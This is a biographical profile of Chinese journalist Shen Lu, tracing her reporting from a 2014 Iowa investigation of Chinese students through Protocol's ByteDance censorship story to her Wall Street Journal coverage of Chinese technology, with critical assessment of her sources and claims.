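# Shen Lu, journalist: reporting on Chinese technology at Protocol and the Wall Street Journal

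## Education and reporting before 2021

Shen Lu is a Chinese journalist from Hangzhou who has covered China for more than a decade, from inside and outside the country. She worked at CNN's Beijing bureau from about the start of 2015 into 2016, at the technology news site Protocol from January 2021, and at the Wall Street Journal from March 2022 until the paper laid her off in September 2025. She has written independently since then. Between CNN and Protocol, she took a master's degree, worked in personal finance journalism, and wrote essays and magazine features, some about the odd position of Chinese reporters like herself.

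### Iowa

Lu began her degree at the University of Iowa in about 2012, judging by *I Thought Studying Journalism outside of China Would Open Doors*, an essay she published in the online magazine ChinaFile in April 2018. She knew little about the school and mainly wanted to avoid the fees of private colleges on the coasts. She picked journalism because she was curious about American society and wanted to improve her English. Few other Chinese students studied journalism, and one who had switched to business asked her how she would ever compete with her American classmates. She earned a B.A. in journalism and art, according to her biography at The Wire China.

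She reported for the campus newspaper, The Daily Iowan, and for IowaWatch, a nonprofit that trains student journalists and publishes their investigations. Her name often appears as Lu Shen on pages from these years. On June 24, 2014, IowaWatch published her investigation of how the university treated its Chinese students. She found that the university had recruited them intensively since 2007 but had done little to bring them into campus life, and that some of its practices kept them apart from Americans.

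By the fall of 2013 the university had 2,266 Chinese students, 1,673 of them undergraduates paying twice the in-state tuition. Lu wrote that the total had almost doubled in six years. That seems too low, because IowaWatch (2015), in a follow-up that December, gave a figure of 568 for 2007, which makes the rise about fourfold. Students from China made up 74% of Iowa's international undergraduates, compared with 28% nationally. Tom Rocklin, the vice president for student life, admitted to Lu that the university had recruited without preparing for the influx.

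Much of the separation came from scheduling. Visa rules kept foreign students from entering the country more than 30 days before classes, so the university held their orientation in the last week before the semester, while American freshmen had theirs over the summer. The two groups could arrive on campus without having met. Late visas also delayed housing applications, and the university put the overflow in temporary quarters such as dormitory lounges, with as many as eight students to a room. Lu reported that the number of international students in temporary housing had fallen from 78 two years earlier to 16 the following year. Social events did little to bring the groups together because the university advertised its pumpkin carvings and egg colorings to international students, and few Americans heard of them.

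The most damaging passages concern a Twitter account that collected insults about Asian students in the fall of 2013. The Daily Iowan ran a column denouncing the account in September. Twenty days later, a student government officer raised the matter with the university's president, Sally Mason, but did not show her the tweets. Mason told Lu that she had not known of the tweets until the interview and might have condemned them publicly if she had. Downing Thomas, the dean of international programs, had known about them but thought a response would only encourage the posters. Rocklin said the university could at least tell international students that it disapproved, but when Lu asked whether it had, he could not remember.

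Lu contrasted this with the University of California, Los Angeles, whose chancellor had issued a statement and a video when a student posted an anti-Asian rant in 2011, and Michigan State, which had responded to similar abuse with a photo campaign. The contrast is stronger evidence for her charge of institutional failure than the separation is, because the experts she interviewed described the same separation on campuses across the country. One Iowa official also told her that some students come only for a degree and do not want to mingle. A note in the story discloses that Lu had helped plan one of the workshops it describes.

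In March 2015 the story won the Society of Professional Journalists' Mark of Excellence Award for online news reporting in the region covering Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska, IowaWatch reported. In May it won the society's national award for the best online news story by a college journalist in 2014. By then Lu was in Beijing. She told IowaWatch (2015) by email that she aimed to be "brutally honest and self-critical" and to defend the interests of a neglected community. The story seems to have changed little on campus. Chinese enrollment had reached 2,842 by the fall of 2015, and a senior who spoke to IowaWatch that December had noticed no difference in four years except the growing numbers.

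### A news assistant in Beijing

Lu graduated in December 2014 and soon joined CNN in Beijing. She says she worked there as a news assistant for 19 months. Wang rounds this up to two years in *Chinese Journalism Graduate Students Face Tough Decisions About Future*, a Boston University student news report. The shorter figure fits better with the start of her master's degree in 2016.

Her 2018 essay describes the job without naming CNN and explains the restrictions behind her title. The Chinese government allows its citizens to do only "auxiliary work" for foreign news organizations, as assistants or researchers, so they cannot work as correspondents for them in China. Foreign bureaus also cannot hire Chinese citizens directly. Lu had to register with the Beijing Service Bureau for Diplomatic Missions, a Foreign Ministry agency that was technically her employer. The news organization paid her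 on a separate scale, with separate benefits, and she learned much later that it classed people like her as temporary employees.

She liked the work and her colleagues, but she could not rise above assistant, even though she reported, wrote and produced. People she met while reporting called her the little Chinese translator, or a running dog for foreigners. She also feared what might happen to her and her family if the government disliked a story. Citing an article in Quartz, Lu writes that Chinese employees at foreign bureaus often do most of the work without a byline, and then take most of the pressure from state security agents, who have less hold over foreign correspondents.

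### Medill and the argument about Chinese journalists

She left for Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism in 2016 and studied business journalism there, a subject she had previously disdained. Her Medill reporting includes *Opportunities open up for women truckers, but their numbers remain small*, published in February 2017, which opens with Cania Eubanks, a 32-year-old driver who calls trucking "a dirty man's job." Lu received a Best in Business Award from the Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing in 2018, probably for this story. The Wire China describes the winning story only as one about female truck drivers, but the subject and date fit.

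While at Medill, she also wrote five commentaries for the website China-US Focus between September 2016 and July 2017. Their subjects included a television drama about social class in China, Chicago's efforts to attract Chinese companies, and the women's marches of January 2017, which reminded her that no such crowd could take to the streets in China. Writing on Singles' Day, the November shopping festival that the e-commerce company Alibaba had built up, she warned against reading record sales as proof of a healthy economy, since marketing pressure drove much of the buying.

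The last of the five, from July 2017, is about Lu herself. Chinese friends had told her, sympathetically, that she had become too Americanized. Lu replied that she was not American and did not want to be, and that living abroad had made her neither a nationalist nor a member of what she called the "China-bashing club." She wrote that it had let her see China's problems more clearly than when she was covering them and living through them. In 2018 she returned to the idea and concluded that a reporter at some distance from her subject has more room to think. This is in slight tension with her belief that a Chinese background is an asset that newsrooms fail to value. The two views are compatible if the asset is knowledge and the distance is physical, and she later combined both by reporting on China from the United States.

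By the spring of 2018, Lu was working in New York for MagnifyMoney, a personal finance website (Ahmed 2022, *WSJ hires Lu to cover Chinese tech*). Her start and end dates there are not on record. The job used neither her Chinese nor her knowledge of China. While working there, she wrote the ChinaFile essay, in which she concluded that the news business in both countries seemed designed to keep people like her out.

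She considers where Chinese graduates of American journalism schools might work. Domestic Chinese media have little use for the skills and ethics they have learned, because censorship prevents coverage of most serious political, economic and social questions. Foreign media in China can hire them only as assistants. That leaves the United States, where an employer has to sponsor them for an H-1B work visa, which is awarded by lottery. In 2017 there were 199,000 applications for 85,000 places, 20,000 of which the government reserved for holders of advanced degrees. The Trump administration was also asking for more paperwork, and formal challenges to applications were 45% higher in the first eight months of 2017 than in the same months of 2016.

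Some of her evidence comes from her own job hunt. A university career adviser told her to leave her nationality out of cover letters so that recruiters would not discard them unread. The same adviser told another Chinese student, already a permanent resident, to take an American first name. Several employers turned Lu down, some citing the visa. When interviews were going badly, she began asking about sponsorship herself, against the usual advice, because ending the matter on her own terms gave her some feeling of control.

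Lu's argument about China is better supported, because it rests on a formal rule she had worked under. Her argument about the United States is only partly supported. She says Chinese applicants have a harder time getting hired than other foreigners and lists language, culture and unfamiliarity with American politics as reasons. But she has no hiring figures by nationality, and the visa lottery she documents treats Indian and Brazilian applicants the same way. An American employer had also hired her and agreed to sponsor her, so her own case doesn't fit the bleakest reading. Wang found similar pessimism in a tiny sample of 22 Chinese graduate students of journalism at three Boston colleges. Of these, 91% were unsure of getting the job they wanted in the United States, and half took a negative view of journalism jobs in China. Lu told Wang that she was in a "no-win situation" and would probably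 leave journalism if she had to go back.

She ended the essay by saying that she had no regrets and hoped Chinese reporters would one day cover their own country for international outlets as freely as Western correspondents cover theirs.

### Chinese Storytellers, ChinaFile and The Wire China

About a year later, in March 2019, Chinese women journalists in the United States, mostly on the East Coast, started a group called Chinese Storytellers to deal with these problems among themselves. Jin Ding, one of the founders, described how it began in *Gender, Community Building and Fighting for Diversity with Jin Ding*, an episode of the podcast Bund to Brooklyn. The founders sent an online form around by word of mouth, got 80 to 100 replies almost at once, and opened a chat group and a newsletter. Members traded advice on visas, freelance work, safety, and how to object when an editor's wording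 on China was wrong. The group was first meant for people who grew up in China and worked for English-language media, but it later let in filmmakers, photographers and anyone else who identified with the name.

Ding did not list the other founders. The evidence that Lu was one of them is her author biography at Prior, a travel publication, which calls her a founding member. Her circumstances closely match Ding's account, but her role in the group is undocumented.

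Lu also held a research fellowship at ChinaFile in New York. The Wire China gives no dates for the fellowship but lists it as a past post, which means it ended by the spring of 2020. "Thwarted at Home, Can China's Feminists Rebuild a Movement Abroad?", which she made with Mengwen Cao and ChinaFile published in August 2019, follows influential thinkers and organizers of China's feminist movement who had moved overseas to find a safer place for their activism. "Pretty Lady Cadres," published there in December 2020, is about women officials. It begins with Wang Fang, a neighborhood Communist Party secretary responsible for 19,000 residents, working around the clock in the first weeks of the coronavirus outbreak.

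Lu turned to technology itself with *Death of a Quantum Man* (2020), a cover story for The Wire China, an online magazine on China's economy. It is about Zhang Shoucheng, a Stanford physicist from Shanghai who took his own life in December 2018, at 55. Zhang had helped lay the foundation for the discovery of topological insulators, materials that conduct electricity on their surfaces but not through their interiors, and colleagues thought he would probably win a Nobel Prize. In 2013, after a visit from a development company backed by Beijing's local government, he and a graduate student founded a venture fund, Danhua Capital. The development company was one of the fund's first investors. Within five years Danhua had raised $400 million and held stakes in more than 100 startups, many working on encryption, artificial intelligence and other technologies with both civilian and military uses.

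Lu traces how Washington grew suspicious of the fund. A Pentagon report mentioned it in January 2018, the US Trade Representative's office named it in March, and an analyst, Elsa Kania, discussed it before a House committee in July. In August Congress tightened the screening of foreign venture investment. Danhua meanwhile changed its name, dropped the Chinese version of its website and moved most of its portfolio out of American companies. The trade office still gave the fund a whole section in its next report, in November. It had not accused Danhua of theft, and Kania told The Wire that she had seen no sign of wrongdoing. But the suspicion had some basis, because the Beijing company stated on its website that its capital went abroad and brought foreign technology back.

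Lu's reporting suggests that scrutiny from Washington was one of several strains on Zhang, though nobody can say how much it contributed to his death. The story's subtitle goes further, placing him among the first casualties of the US-China trade war. A friend who had tea with Zhang the day before he died recalled that he was holding the November report and worrying about what it would lead to. But the medical examiner's file, which The Wire obtained, records severe depression and a hospital stay in 2015. His wife spoke of failed investments, and a Stanford colleague, the Nobel laureate Robert Laughlin, found him despondent over a physics prize that had gone to two others. Lu is firmer about the rumor that Zhang was under investigation. His family denied it, and the FBI found no records on him in response to a Freedom of Information Act request. A family spokesman said that agents had spoken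 to Zhang in 2010 or 2011 to advise caution about a Chinese state program for recruiting scientists abroad.

For the article, Lu used American government reports and investment data, as well as Chinese corporate websites and Zhang's speeches in Chinese. This research drew on her bilingualism, which had not helped her in her 2017 job search. Her biography at Foreign Policy, another magazine she wrote for, lists her subjects as US-China relations, technology, immigration and culture. In January 2021 Protocol hired her as a founding reporter on its China team.

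## Protocol and its China newsletter, 2021 to 2022

### The site and its China team

Robert Allbritton, then the owner of Politico, launched Protocol in February 2020 as a separate company. Its executive editor, Tim Grieve, promised coverage of the "people, power, and politics of tech" for decision-makers in business and public policy, Benton (2020) reported for Nieman Lab. The pandemic shut down much of the economy within weeks. Protocol laid off 13 people, about a third of its staff, according to Axios' *Protocol, the tech-focused website from Politico, to shutter* (2022).

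Less than a year later, on January 27, 2021, the site's new team, Protocol China, began publishing under David Wertime, who also wrote Politico's newsletter China Watcher. Lu's colleagues there included the reporter Zeyi Yang and the data scientist Clara Wang. According to Politico (2021), the team would explain how Beijing regulates its technology sector.

Protocol also hoped to sell data. Clara Wang (2021), in *Protocol China Data Analyses and Articles*, describes building a subscription database for investors and government affairs staff from public sources, most of them in Chinese. She had a working prototype in five months and also wrote two research reports a month. When she had time, she worked with the reporters. She and Lu wrote an article on technology companies listing on Shanghai's Star Market, for which Wang gathered, translated and charted the figures.

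The team's newsletter came out weekly with a short item from Wang in each issue, and Lu was writing it by the time she left Protocol. China Watcher also advertised the team's work every week. In the first week of February 2021, *Beijing and Washington settle in to frosty silence* (Wertime, 2021) listed an article by Lu on the large, neglected market for technology for older people, one by Yang on an app that exposes life inside big technology companies, and a joint article on why Clubhouse, a live audio chat app, was suddenly popular with China's elites. The next week's list in Politico covered reckless microlending, an addictive shopping app, and Steam, an online games store that still ran its global platform inside China. Lu also passed items to Wertime, including one about tea sellers on the shopping site Taobao who were offering 357 grams of "Biden" Pu'er for about $9 and had sold a Trump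 tea four years earlier.

Lu had joined in the middle of a government campaign against China's largest technology companies. According to Lawfare, the campaign began in earnest in November 2020, after comments by Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and the financial company Ant Group. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba a record $2.8 billion for monopolistic behavior, as Courthouse News noted. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the government's internet regulator, then investigated the ride-hailing company Didi, a trucking platform and a recruitment site, all of which had American listings. In August 2021 the same regulator published draft rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what each user sees. The final rules, which took effect in March 2022, require companies to let users turn off personalized recommendations and to register algorithms that could sway public opinion.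 Chinese regulation already gave platforms "primary responsibility" for policing their users' content, a heavier burden than platforms carry elsewhere, according to *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics*.

### Inside ByteDance's moderation system

Lu's most detailed account of how a company carried out that duty appeared on February 18, 2021, three weeks after the team's launch. *I Helped Build ByteDance's Censorship Machine* (2021) is an as-told-to article, which a reporter writes from interviews in the source's first-person voice. The source, called by the pseudonym Li An, had worked for ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. Li An developed tools for content moderation, which means finding and removing posts, videos or livestreams that break a platform's rules or the law. In China this includes political censorship.

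The story begins in February 2020, on the night that Li Wenliang died. He was a Wuhan doctor whom the government had intimidated for warning colleagues about the new coronavirus, and who then caught it. Li An wrote about his death on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and Weibo deleted the account. Li An felt more guilt than anger, because ByteDance's moderators were using Li An's tools to do the same to other people.

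According to Lu's article, day-to-day censorship at ByteDance started with instructions from the Cyberspace Administration, the regulator, which sometimes sent the company's Content Quality Center more than 100 in a day. The center assigned different teams to apply each one. They had to watch for new violations and search old material to decide whether it could stay up.

Livestreams need faster moderation because the audience hears the words as the streamer speaks them. ByteDance's software transcribed the audio of every stream. Algorithms compared the transcript with a long, constantly changing list of sensitive words, names and dates, and ran it through language-processing models. They then flagged any stream they rated risky enough for a person to watch. When a streamer mentioned a sensitive term, a moderator received the original clip and a transcript showing where the term came up. The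 moderator then decided whether to end the stream and suspend or delete the account.

The Content Quality Center drew up lists of terms for sensitive dates, such as China's National Day, the Communist Party's birthday and the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Afterward, staff met to discuss what had worked. ByteDance kept a white list of accounts exempt from the system. It covered state media, government agencies and a few extremely popular influencers, whose compliance the company took for granted. ByteDance also assigned moderators to watch certain influencers' channels in case the system deleted something by mistake.

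About 50 people worked on the product team and 100 to 150 engineers on the technical team. ByteDance had about 20,000 moderators in China, some of them contractors, at what it called "bases" in Tianjin, Chengdu, Jinan and other cities. That is at least 100 moderators for every person building their tools, even though the builders were assigned to catch as much as possible with as few people as possible. One of Li An's tools let a moderator submit a video clip and find similar ones in the company's database.

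The bases also asked several times for a tool that would detect when someone on Douyin was speaking Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region, and cut off the livestream automatically. The engineers never built it. When moderators could not understand a streamer's language or dialect, they already warned the streamer to switch to Mandarin, and ended the stream by hand if the streamer refused, whatever the subject. With Uyghur, they feared missing something that the authorities would call separatism or terrorism, and an algorithm would have relieved them of that responsibility.

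Li An's team decided against it for practical reasons. ByteDance had too little recorded Uyghur, and moderators were already watching the most popular streams closely. The shortage resembles the "authoritarian data problem" that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes, in which tighter repression of speech leaves a state with less material for training its censorship software. Carnegie mainly discusses self-censorship and coded language, but ByteDance's practice of shutting down streams in other languages could have had the same effect. The team might have decided differently with more data, so its decision is not evidence of restraint by the company.

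Li An says political speech made up a tiny share of what ByteDance removed, because Chinese users know what to avoid. Moderators mostly dealt with pornography, nudity, swearing, graphic images, unauthorized sales and copyright violations. *Service-Level Censorship*, a study by Batke and Edelson for ChinaFile, counts a removal as censorship only if the government asks for it and the company would suffer real consequences for refusing. By that definition, some of ByteDance's removals were ordinary moderation.

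ByteDance feared political mistakes out of proportion to their number. When the moderation system went down for a few minutes, the staff worried about what might get through. Li An thought the company was especially vulnerable because it was young and lacked the government connections of older technology companies. Many of the staff, including some who had studied journalism, were uneasy about the work. Li An had hoped to let a little more speech through but found that a single employee had little influence.

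### Checking Li An's account

All of this comes from one source, Li An, whom readers cannot identify. The article includes no response from ByteDance and no documents, and it describes the company as of early 2020, a year before publication. Li An's team had no direct contact with moderators or regulators, so Li An knew the software firsthand but probably learned about the government's instructions and the work at the bases from meetings and colleagues.

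The description of the software is the easiest part of Li An's account to support. Huya, another Chinese livestreaming company, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in its filing for 2020 that an automated system compared images, sound and text with its databases in real time, then sent what it flagged to human reviewers. The filing, which Batke and Edelson quote, shows that the technique was in commercial use in China at the time, but not that ByteDance used it as Li An describes.

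China Media Project's *Don't You Dare Say WeChat* (July 2022) described a veteran livestreamer whose broadcasts Douyin had interrupted, citing suspected attempts to steer viewers to other platforms. He had apparently prompted the interruptions by mentioning rivals such as WeChat. The case fits Li An's claim that ByteDance monitored speech during livestreams for business as well as political reasons.

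Another former ByteDance worker, Zeng Jiajun, gave a similar account under his own name in October 2022. He told the news agency AFP about automatic transcription, flagging and human review, in a story excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2022). According to the version in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, he assumed that speaking openly would leave him unable to return to China for at least ten years. His story makes Li An's more believable but doesn't prove it, because Li An's anonymity makes it impossible to check how independent the two accounts are.

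Li An's figure of 20,000 moderators is plausible, though no published count confirms it. Fan (2018) reported in *Why China Cracked Down on the Social-Media Giant Bytedance*, for The New Yorker, that ByteDance had promised in April 2018 to increase its censors from 6,000 to 10,000. Batke and Edelson cite a Chinese outlet that counted more than 3,000 in one city in 2019. Several bases of that size would bring the total near 20,000.

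The figure of 100 government instructions a day is harder to interpret. Batke and Edelson find that Beijing gives orders about specific cases, but that companies mostly have to decide for themselves what to ban. They point out that lists of banned words differ between companies, which would be odd if the government supplied them. Li An's account is compatible with this, because the Content Quality Center wrote its own lists for sensitive dates. Still, a company receiving that many orders was getting a good deal of guidance. Li An says "sometimes," so the figure applies to the busiest days and is not an average.

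The white list seems to conflict with research that Batke and Edelson cite. In a 2021 study, Mary Gallagher and Blake Miller found that Chinese platforms choose which users to report to the authorities based more on how influential the users are than on what they post about, which suggests that famous people should get more scrutiny. Both accounts could be true if ByteDance exempted only the few stars it already trusted. Miller has also found that Weibo disobeyed some government instructions to keep users engaged. Li An describes no such defiance at ByteDance, though an engineer on a support team might not have known of it.

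The fear of political trouble was justified. In 2020 the Cyberspace Administration commissioned a system that would post forbidden material on commercial platforms to test how they responded, according to procurement records that Batke and Edelson cite.

Outside China, the article drew attention mostly for its connection to TikTok. Netzpolitik's *TikTok: Insider berichtet über Zensurtechniken bei ByteDance* opened by reporting that ByteDance had developed TikTok's moderation technology in China until at least early 2020. That is a fair reading, since Li An says the team's tools supported moderation across the company. But the Content Quality Center, which received the government's instructions, oversaw moderation only within China, so the article does not show that those instructions applied to TikTok. Li An also says ByteDance later cut its Chinese engineers' access to overseas products.

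The German site goes too far when it says that ByteDance's moderators kept the company entirely out of trouble with the state. Li An recalled no major trouble during one period of employment, and ByteDance's 2018 promise to hire more censors followed a public confrontation between the government and its chief executive, Zhang Yiming. Li An also overreaches at the end of the article, suggesting that a platform able to reject censorship orders might have saved millions of lives. A description of moderation software can't support that estimate, and saving those lives would also have required officials to act on the warnings.

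### Alibaba's committee

In August 2021, Lu reported that Alibaba had formed a committee of five women executives after an employee accused her manager of rape. Lu had already worked on Chinese feminism for ChinaFile in 2019, and while at Protocol she discussed the movement on Schneider's podcast, ChinaTalk. They talked about misogynist material on the video site Bilibili, the difficulties women faced at China's leading technology companies, and the case of Xianzi, a former television intern who had accused a well-known host of sexual harassment.

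The Alibaba employee had posted an 11-page account on the company's internal network on a Saturday. She wrote that her manager and a client had sexually assaulted her, and that her superiors and the human resources department had not taken the matter seriously in the five days since she reported it. By Monday, Alibaba had fired the manager. The chief executive, Daniel Zhang, told staff that the man had admitted to "intimate acts" while she was drunk and that the police were investigating. Chinese state media criticized the company for doing nothing until she went public, according to Insurance Journal (2021).

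The committee reported directly to Alibaba's board. Jane Jiang Fang, the deputy chief of human resources, led it, and the other members were the chief financial officer, the general counsel, the chief risk officer and the chief people officer, Judy Tong Wenhong. Zhou named the members in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Tong was a strange choice. Alibaba had just given her a demerit over the case, and Zhang had criticized the human resources department for showing too little care, according to UNLEASH's *Alibaba reshapes harassment policy after manager dismissal*. Two of the five members were therefore leaders of the department that had failed the employee.

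Alibaba also set up a hotline for complaints, but by the end of August it had fired staff for leaking the employee's account, saying they had broken its rules on internal forums, according to *Alibaba fires the staffers who leaked the sexual assault allegations* (Liu and Huang, 2021). Later that year it dismissed the woman herself, according to Fortune (2021). She had told a Chinese newspaper that many women had written to her about assaults and forced drinking at work, and that most had kept quiet for fear of reprisals. The dismissals gave other employees a reason to keep quiet too, whatever the committee intended.

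### Lu's departure and Protocol's closure

Lu rose to senior reporter, covering technology, politics and society. Ahmed reported on March 31, 2022, that she had left for the Wall Street Journal's China bureau. Earlier that year, Protocol's president had told Axios that the site was growing and planned to add 25 jobs, some for new newsletters on climate and policy.

The German publisher Axel Springer agreed in 2021 to buy Politico's whole operation, including Protocol, as Columbia Journalism Review reported. It completed the purchase that October, and Protocol, which had run independently of Politico, became part of the same company, Politico Media Group.

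In November 2022, about eight months after Lu left, the group's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, told staff that Protocol would shut down. Management had considered keeping the site as a separate company or merging it into another Axel Springer brand, but decided that a standalone Protocol no longer made sense. People familiar with the matter told CNN that big technology companies were struggling and that Protocol found it hard to sell them advertising. Dozens of its roughly 60 employees expected to lose their jobs. Protocol stopped publishing stories that month and ended all its newsletters except the main one, Source Code, which it planned to close in December.

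## The Wall Street Journal, the 2025 layoff and after

Lu had joined the Wall Street Journal's China bureau by the end of March 2022, before Protocol closed, to cover Chinese technology "and more," as Ahmed put it. Roush (2025), in *WSJ reporter Lu among the layoffs*, described her beat as the intersection of technology and society in China. Over three and a half years, she covered English teachers selling rice, a search company's stock of chips, a fast-fashion retailer and a department of the Communist Party.

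Lu could have worked for the Journal's China bureau from outside China, where the government had allowed her to work for CNN only as an assistant. Her ChinaFile biography lists work for the Journal, CNN and other organizations in "China and New York" without specifying which jobs were where. Her CNN job was in Beijing, so she probably spent at least part of her time at the Journal in New York. Her last story for the paper has a Hangzhou dateline, which suggests she reported it from there.

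### New Oriental's second business

In July 2022, Lu wrote about New Oriental, once China's largest and best-known English tutoring company. The government had cracked down on private tutoring for school-age children in 2021, the same year it campaigned against the big internet platforms. New Oriental's market value fell by 90% and its revenue by 80%, and it laid off tens of thousands of people, according to Sixth Tone, an English-language news site based in Shanghai. Its founder, Yu Minhong, kept a few teachers to sell farm produce on livestreams under the name Oriental Selection.

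The new business began badly. A heavily promoted livestream that Yu hosted in December 2021 sold only 5 million yuan of goods, about $785,000. Over the next six months, sales hovered below 1 million yuan a day, according to TechNode's *Chinese education giant New Oriental finds new success in livestream e-commerce* (2022). Then the hosts began teaching English while they sold. On June 10, a host selling bags of rice for 80 yuan asked viewers whether the price was fair, then used a small whiteboard to teach them "bargain," "cost-effective" and "unforgettable." The broadcasts became a sensation on the Chinese internet within days.

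The teachers were now giving free lessons of the kind they used to sell, and making their money by selling rice. Lu's story appeared about a month after the breakthrough, too soon to know whether the format would last. Judging by the earlier figures, the company had to grow a lot. Even at 1 million yuan a day, Oriental Selection would have sold about $55 million of goods in a year, and some of that would have gone to suppliers. TechNode also noted that thousands of celebrities and online personalities were crowding into the same business.

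### Baidu and the chip restrictions

That fall, Lu reported on a company trying to act ahead of new US export controls. On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department announced that, starting two weeks later, it would require licenses to export certain advanced computing chips to China or to supply its supercomputers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rules also restricted the equipment and American expertise that Chinese factories needed to make advanced chips, and the department would by default refuse licenses for Chinese-owned plants.

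Baidu, which runs China's main search engine and works on AI and self-driving cars, told investors on November 22 that it could cope with US restrictions on chip exports. Lu reported its claim that stockpiled chips would soften the effect. According to Quartz's *China's Baidu is shrugging off US chip export restrictions*, the company planned to use its stockpile in the near term, switch to alternatives of "almost the same effectiveness and efficiency" in the medium term, and eventually develop its own AI chip. Baidu said that most of its cloud and AI business did not depend heavily on the most advanced chips, and that the rules did not cover the chips in its cars. It also expected to benefit, because the restrictions would create openings for Chinese chip companies. Quartz attributed these remarks to the chief executive, Robin Li, while the Journal named Dou Shen, who ran the cloud business.

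Baidu had reason to sound confident because it was talking to its shareholders. Its quarterly revenue of 32.5 billion yuan had also beaten forecasts, and its shares rose more than 3.5% after the report. The timing proved awkward because OpenAI released ChatGPT eight days later, and Baidu was soon building a rival chatbot, Ernie Bot, which needed a great deal of computing power.

A year later, Baidu was still relying on its chip reserve. *Baidu Says Chip Reserves Can Power its AI Chatbot* (Li, 2023) reported that Robin Li expected the reserve to last for another year or two of improvements to Ernie Bot. The first part of Baidu's 2022 claim had therefore held up, though the company may have bought more chips in the meantime. Its view of the longer term had changed. In 2022, Baidu had presented the restrictions as an opportunity, but Robin Li now said that trouble getting the most advanced chips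 would inevitably affect AI development in China as a whole.

### Shein and Washington

Shein, an online clothing retailer founded in China, had half of the American fast-fashion market in November 2022, according to Bloomberg Second Measure. In June 2023, Lu described the company's attempts to distance itself from China as relations between China and the United States worsened. The Messenger (2023), an American news site, summarized her story the day it came out. Shein had started by addressing American lawmakers' concerns about its cotton. It was also funding underprivileged designers around the world, improving conditions for garment workers and offsetting its carbon emissions.

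The cotton mattered because of a new federal law against importing goods made with the forced labor of Uyghurs. Two members of Congress, the Democrat Jennifer Wexton and the Republican Young Kim, had pressed Shein to say whether it used cotton from Xinjiang. According to The Messenger, Shein told the Journal that it allowed no sourcing from Xinjiang and had no manufacturers there. Having no manufacturers there would not rule out Xinjiang cotton, which can be spun and sewn elsewhere. The Journal cited official Chinese figures showing that Xinjiang grows almost 90% of the country's cotton. Shein therefore had to ensure that its suppliers in China bought cotton from other regions or from abroad, which is hard for an outsider to check.

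Other evidence The Messenger collected suggests that Shein's practices lagged behind its campaign. A British television documentary had found people at Shein's suppliers working 75 hours a week (The Messenger calls these "75-hour shifts," which must mean weeks). Shein scored 2% on an index of how much fashion brands disclose, up from zero in 2021. This doesn't disprove the improvements Lu described, but they started from a very low base. Kim later posted The Messenger's article on her congressional website.

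Lu wrote about Shein again in May 2024, when the company's plan to list shares in the United States had stalled despite a year of trying to look less Chinese.

Lu and her colleague Chun Han Wong also covered the Communist Party's "society work" department. The party created it in 2023 to strengthen its presence in private companies and industry associations, and among newer groups of workers such as delivery couriers. Many of these people work for or through the technology companies on Lu's beat.

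### Chinese students again

In late May 2025, Lu returned to the subject of her first prize-winning story. With Liyan Qi and Ming Li, she used five charts to show how targeting Chinese students' visas could hurt American universities and research. Lu (2025) summarized the main numbers in a Bluesky thread. One in four international students in the United States came from China. India now sent more students overall, but China still sent the most undergraduates, who usually pay full tuition.

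The number of Chinese students had dropped by a quarter since its peak in 2019, partly because of political tensions, but it had held steady at the top universities and in graduate programs. The decline must therefore have come mostly from undergraduates at less selective schools. Universities like Iowa, Lu's own school, had come to depend on these students' tuition when she investigated it in 2014. Further visa restrictions would hurt such schools mainly financially.

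Research would suffer from the loss of doctoral students. Chinese citizens made up 36% of the international students receiving doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Republican lawmakers said these students rushed home with what they had learned, but Lu disputed this and linked to the Journal's article. She also quoted the scholar Yingyi Ma, who thought the loss of talent would have "even graver consequences" than the loss of money.

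### How Hangzhou became an AI center

Lu's last story for the Journal, in September 2025, explained how her hometown, Hangzhou, once known mainly for its scenery, had become a center of artificial intelligence. She gave four causes: former employees of Alibaba, which is based there; local universities; local government money; and the success of DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company. DeepSeek had startled the technology industry in January 2025 with an AI system that it said had cost a small fraction of what its Silicon Valley competitors spent.

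The story also described an "innovation corridor" inspired by Silicon Valley that the government was building in the west of the city, according to *How Hangzhou, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, became China's AI hub*, an entry on the AI news aggregator Ben's Bites. A summary by illuminem, a sustainability website, traced the boom to Alibaba's founding more than 20 years earlier and added warnings about data centers' energy use.

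The New York Times reported from the city the same year and found much the same causes. Its article, republished as The Star's *The coder 'village' at the heart of China's AI frenzy* (2025), is set mostly in Liangzhu, a quiet suburb where young programmers write code in coffee shops by day and play games together at night. Many were waiting out noncompete agreements with large companies such as ByteDance before starting their own businesses. On weekends, people flew in from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen to hire programmers.

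Felix Tao, who hosted one gathering in Liangzhu, fits Lu's first explanation for the supply of talent. He helped found an AI research laboratory at Alibaba, then left in 2022 to start a company called Mindverse. Another founder, Mingming Zhu, whose company Rokid makes AI-enabled glasses, invited the heads of Hangzhou's six best-known startups to dinner. Most of the six had either studied at Zhejiang University, also in Hangzhou, or worked at Alibaba. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was one of those who had studied at the university. The guests' backgrounds support both of Lu's explanations but don't show which mattered more.

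According to The Star, provincial and local authorities began offering subsidies and tax breaks to new companies about a decade earlier, helping hundreds of startups. Zhu said that officials had also introduced him to Rokid's earliest investors, including Jack Ma of Alibaba.

The city has since offered companies computing vouchers worth 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) over four years, according to China Daily's *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub*. Combined subsidies can cover up to 60% of a company's computing costs. If the vouchers alone covered 60% of every company's costs, they would support about 17 billion yuan of computing. The city also offers grants of up to 50 million yuan for a single project. It aims to have more than 700 key AI companies and at least two world-class foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems on which other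 AI products are built.

But the subsidies of the past decade came too late to explain how Hangzhou became a technology city. Alibaba, the games company NetEase and the surveillance camera maker Hikvision had already grown up there. DeepSeek's success also came too late. It can explain why investors and programmers have looked to Hangzhou since January 2025, but not why the city produced DeepSeek. Lu's four causes make more sense as a sequence, in which Alibaba and the university supplied the people, the subsidies made it cheaper for them to start companies, and DeepSeek brought attention to the city.

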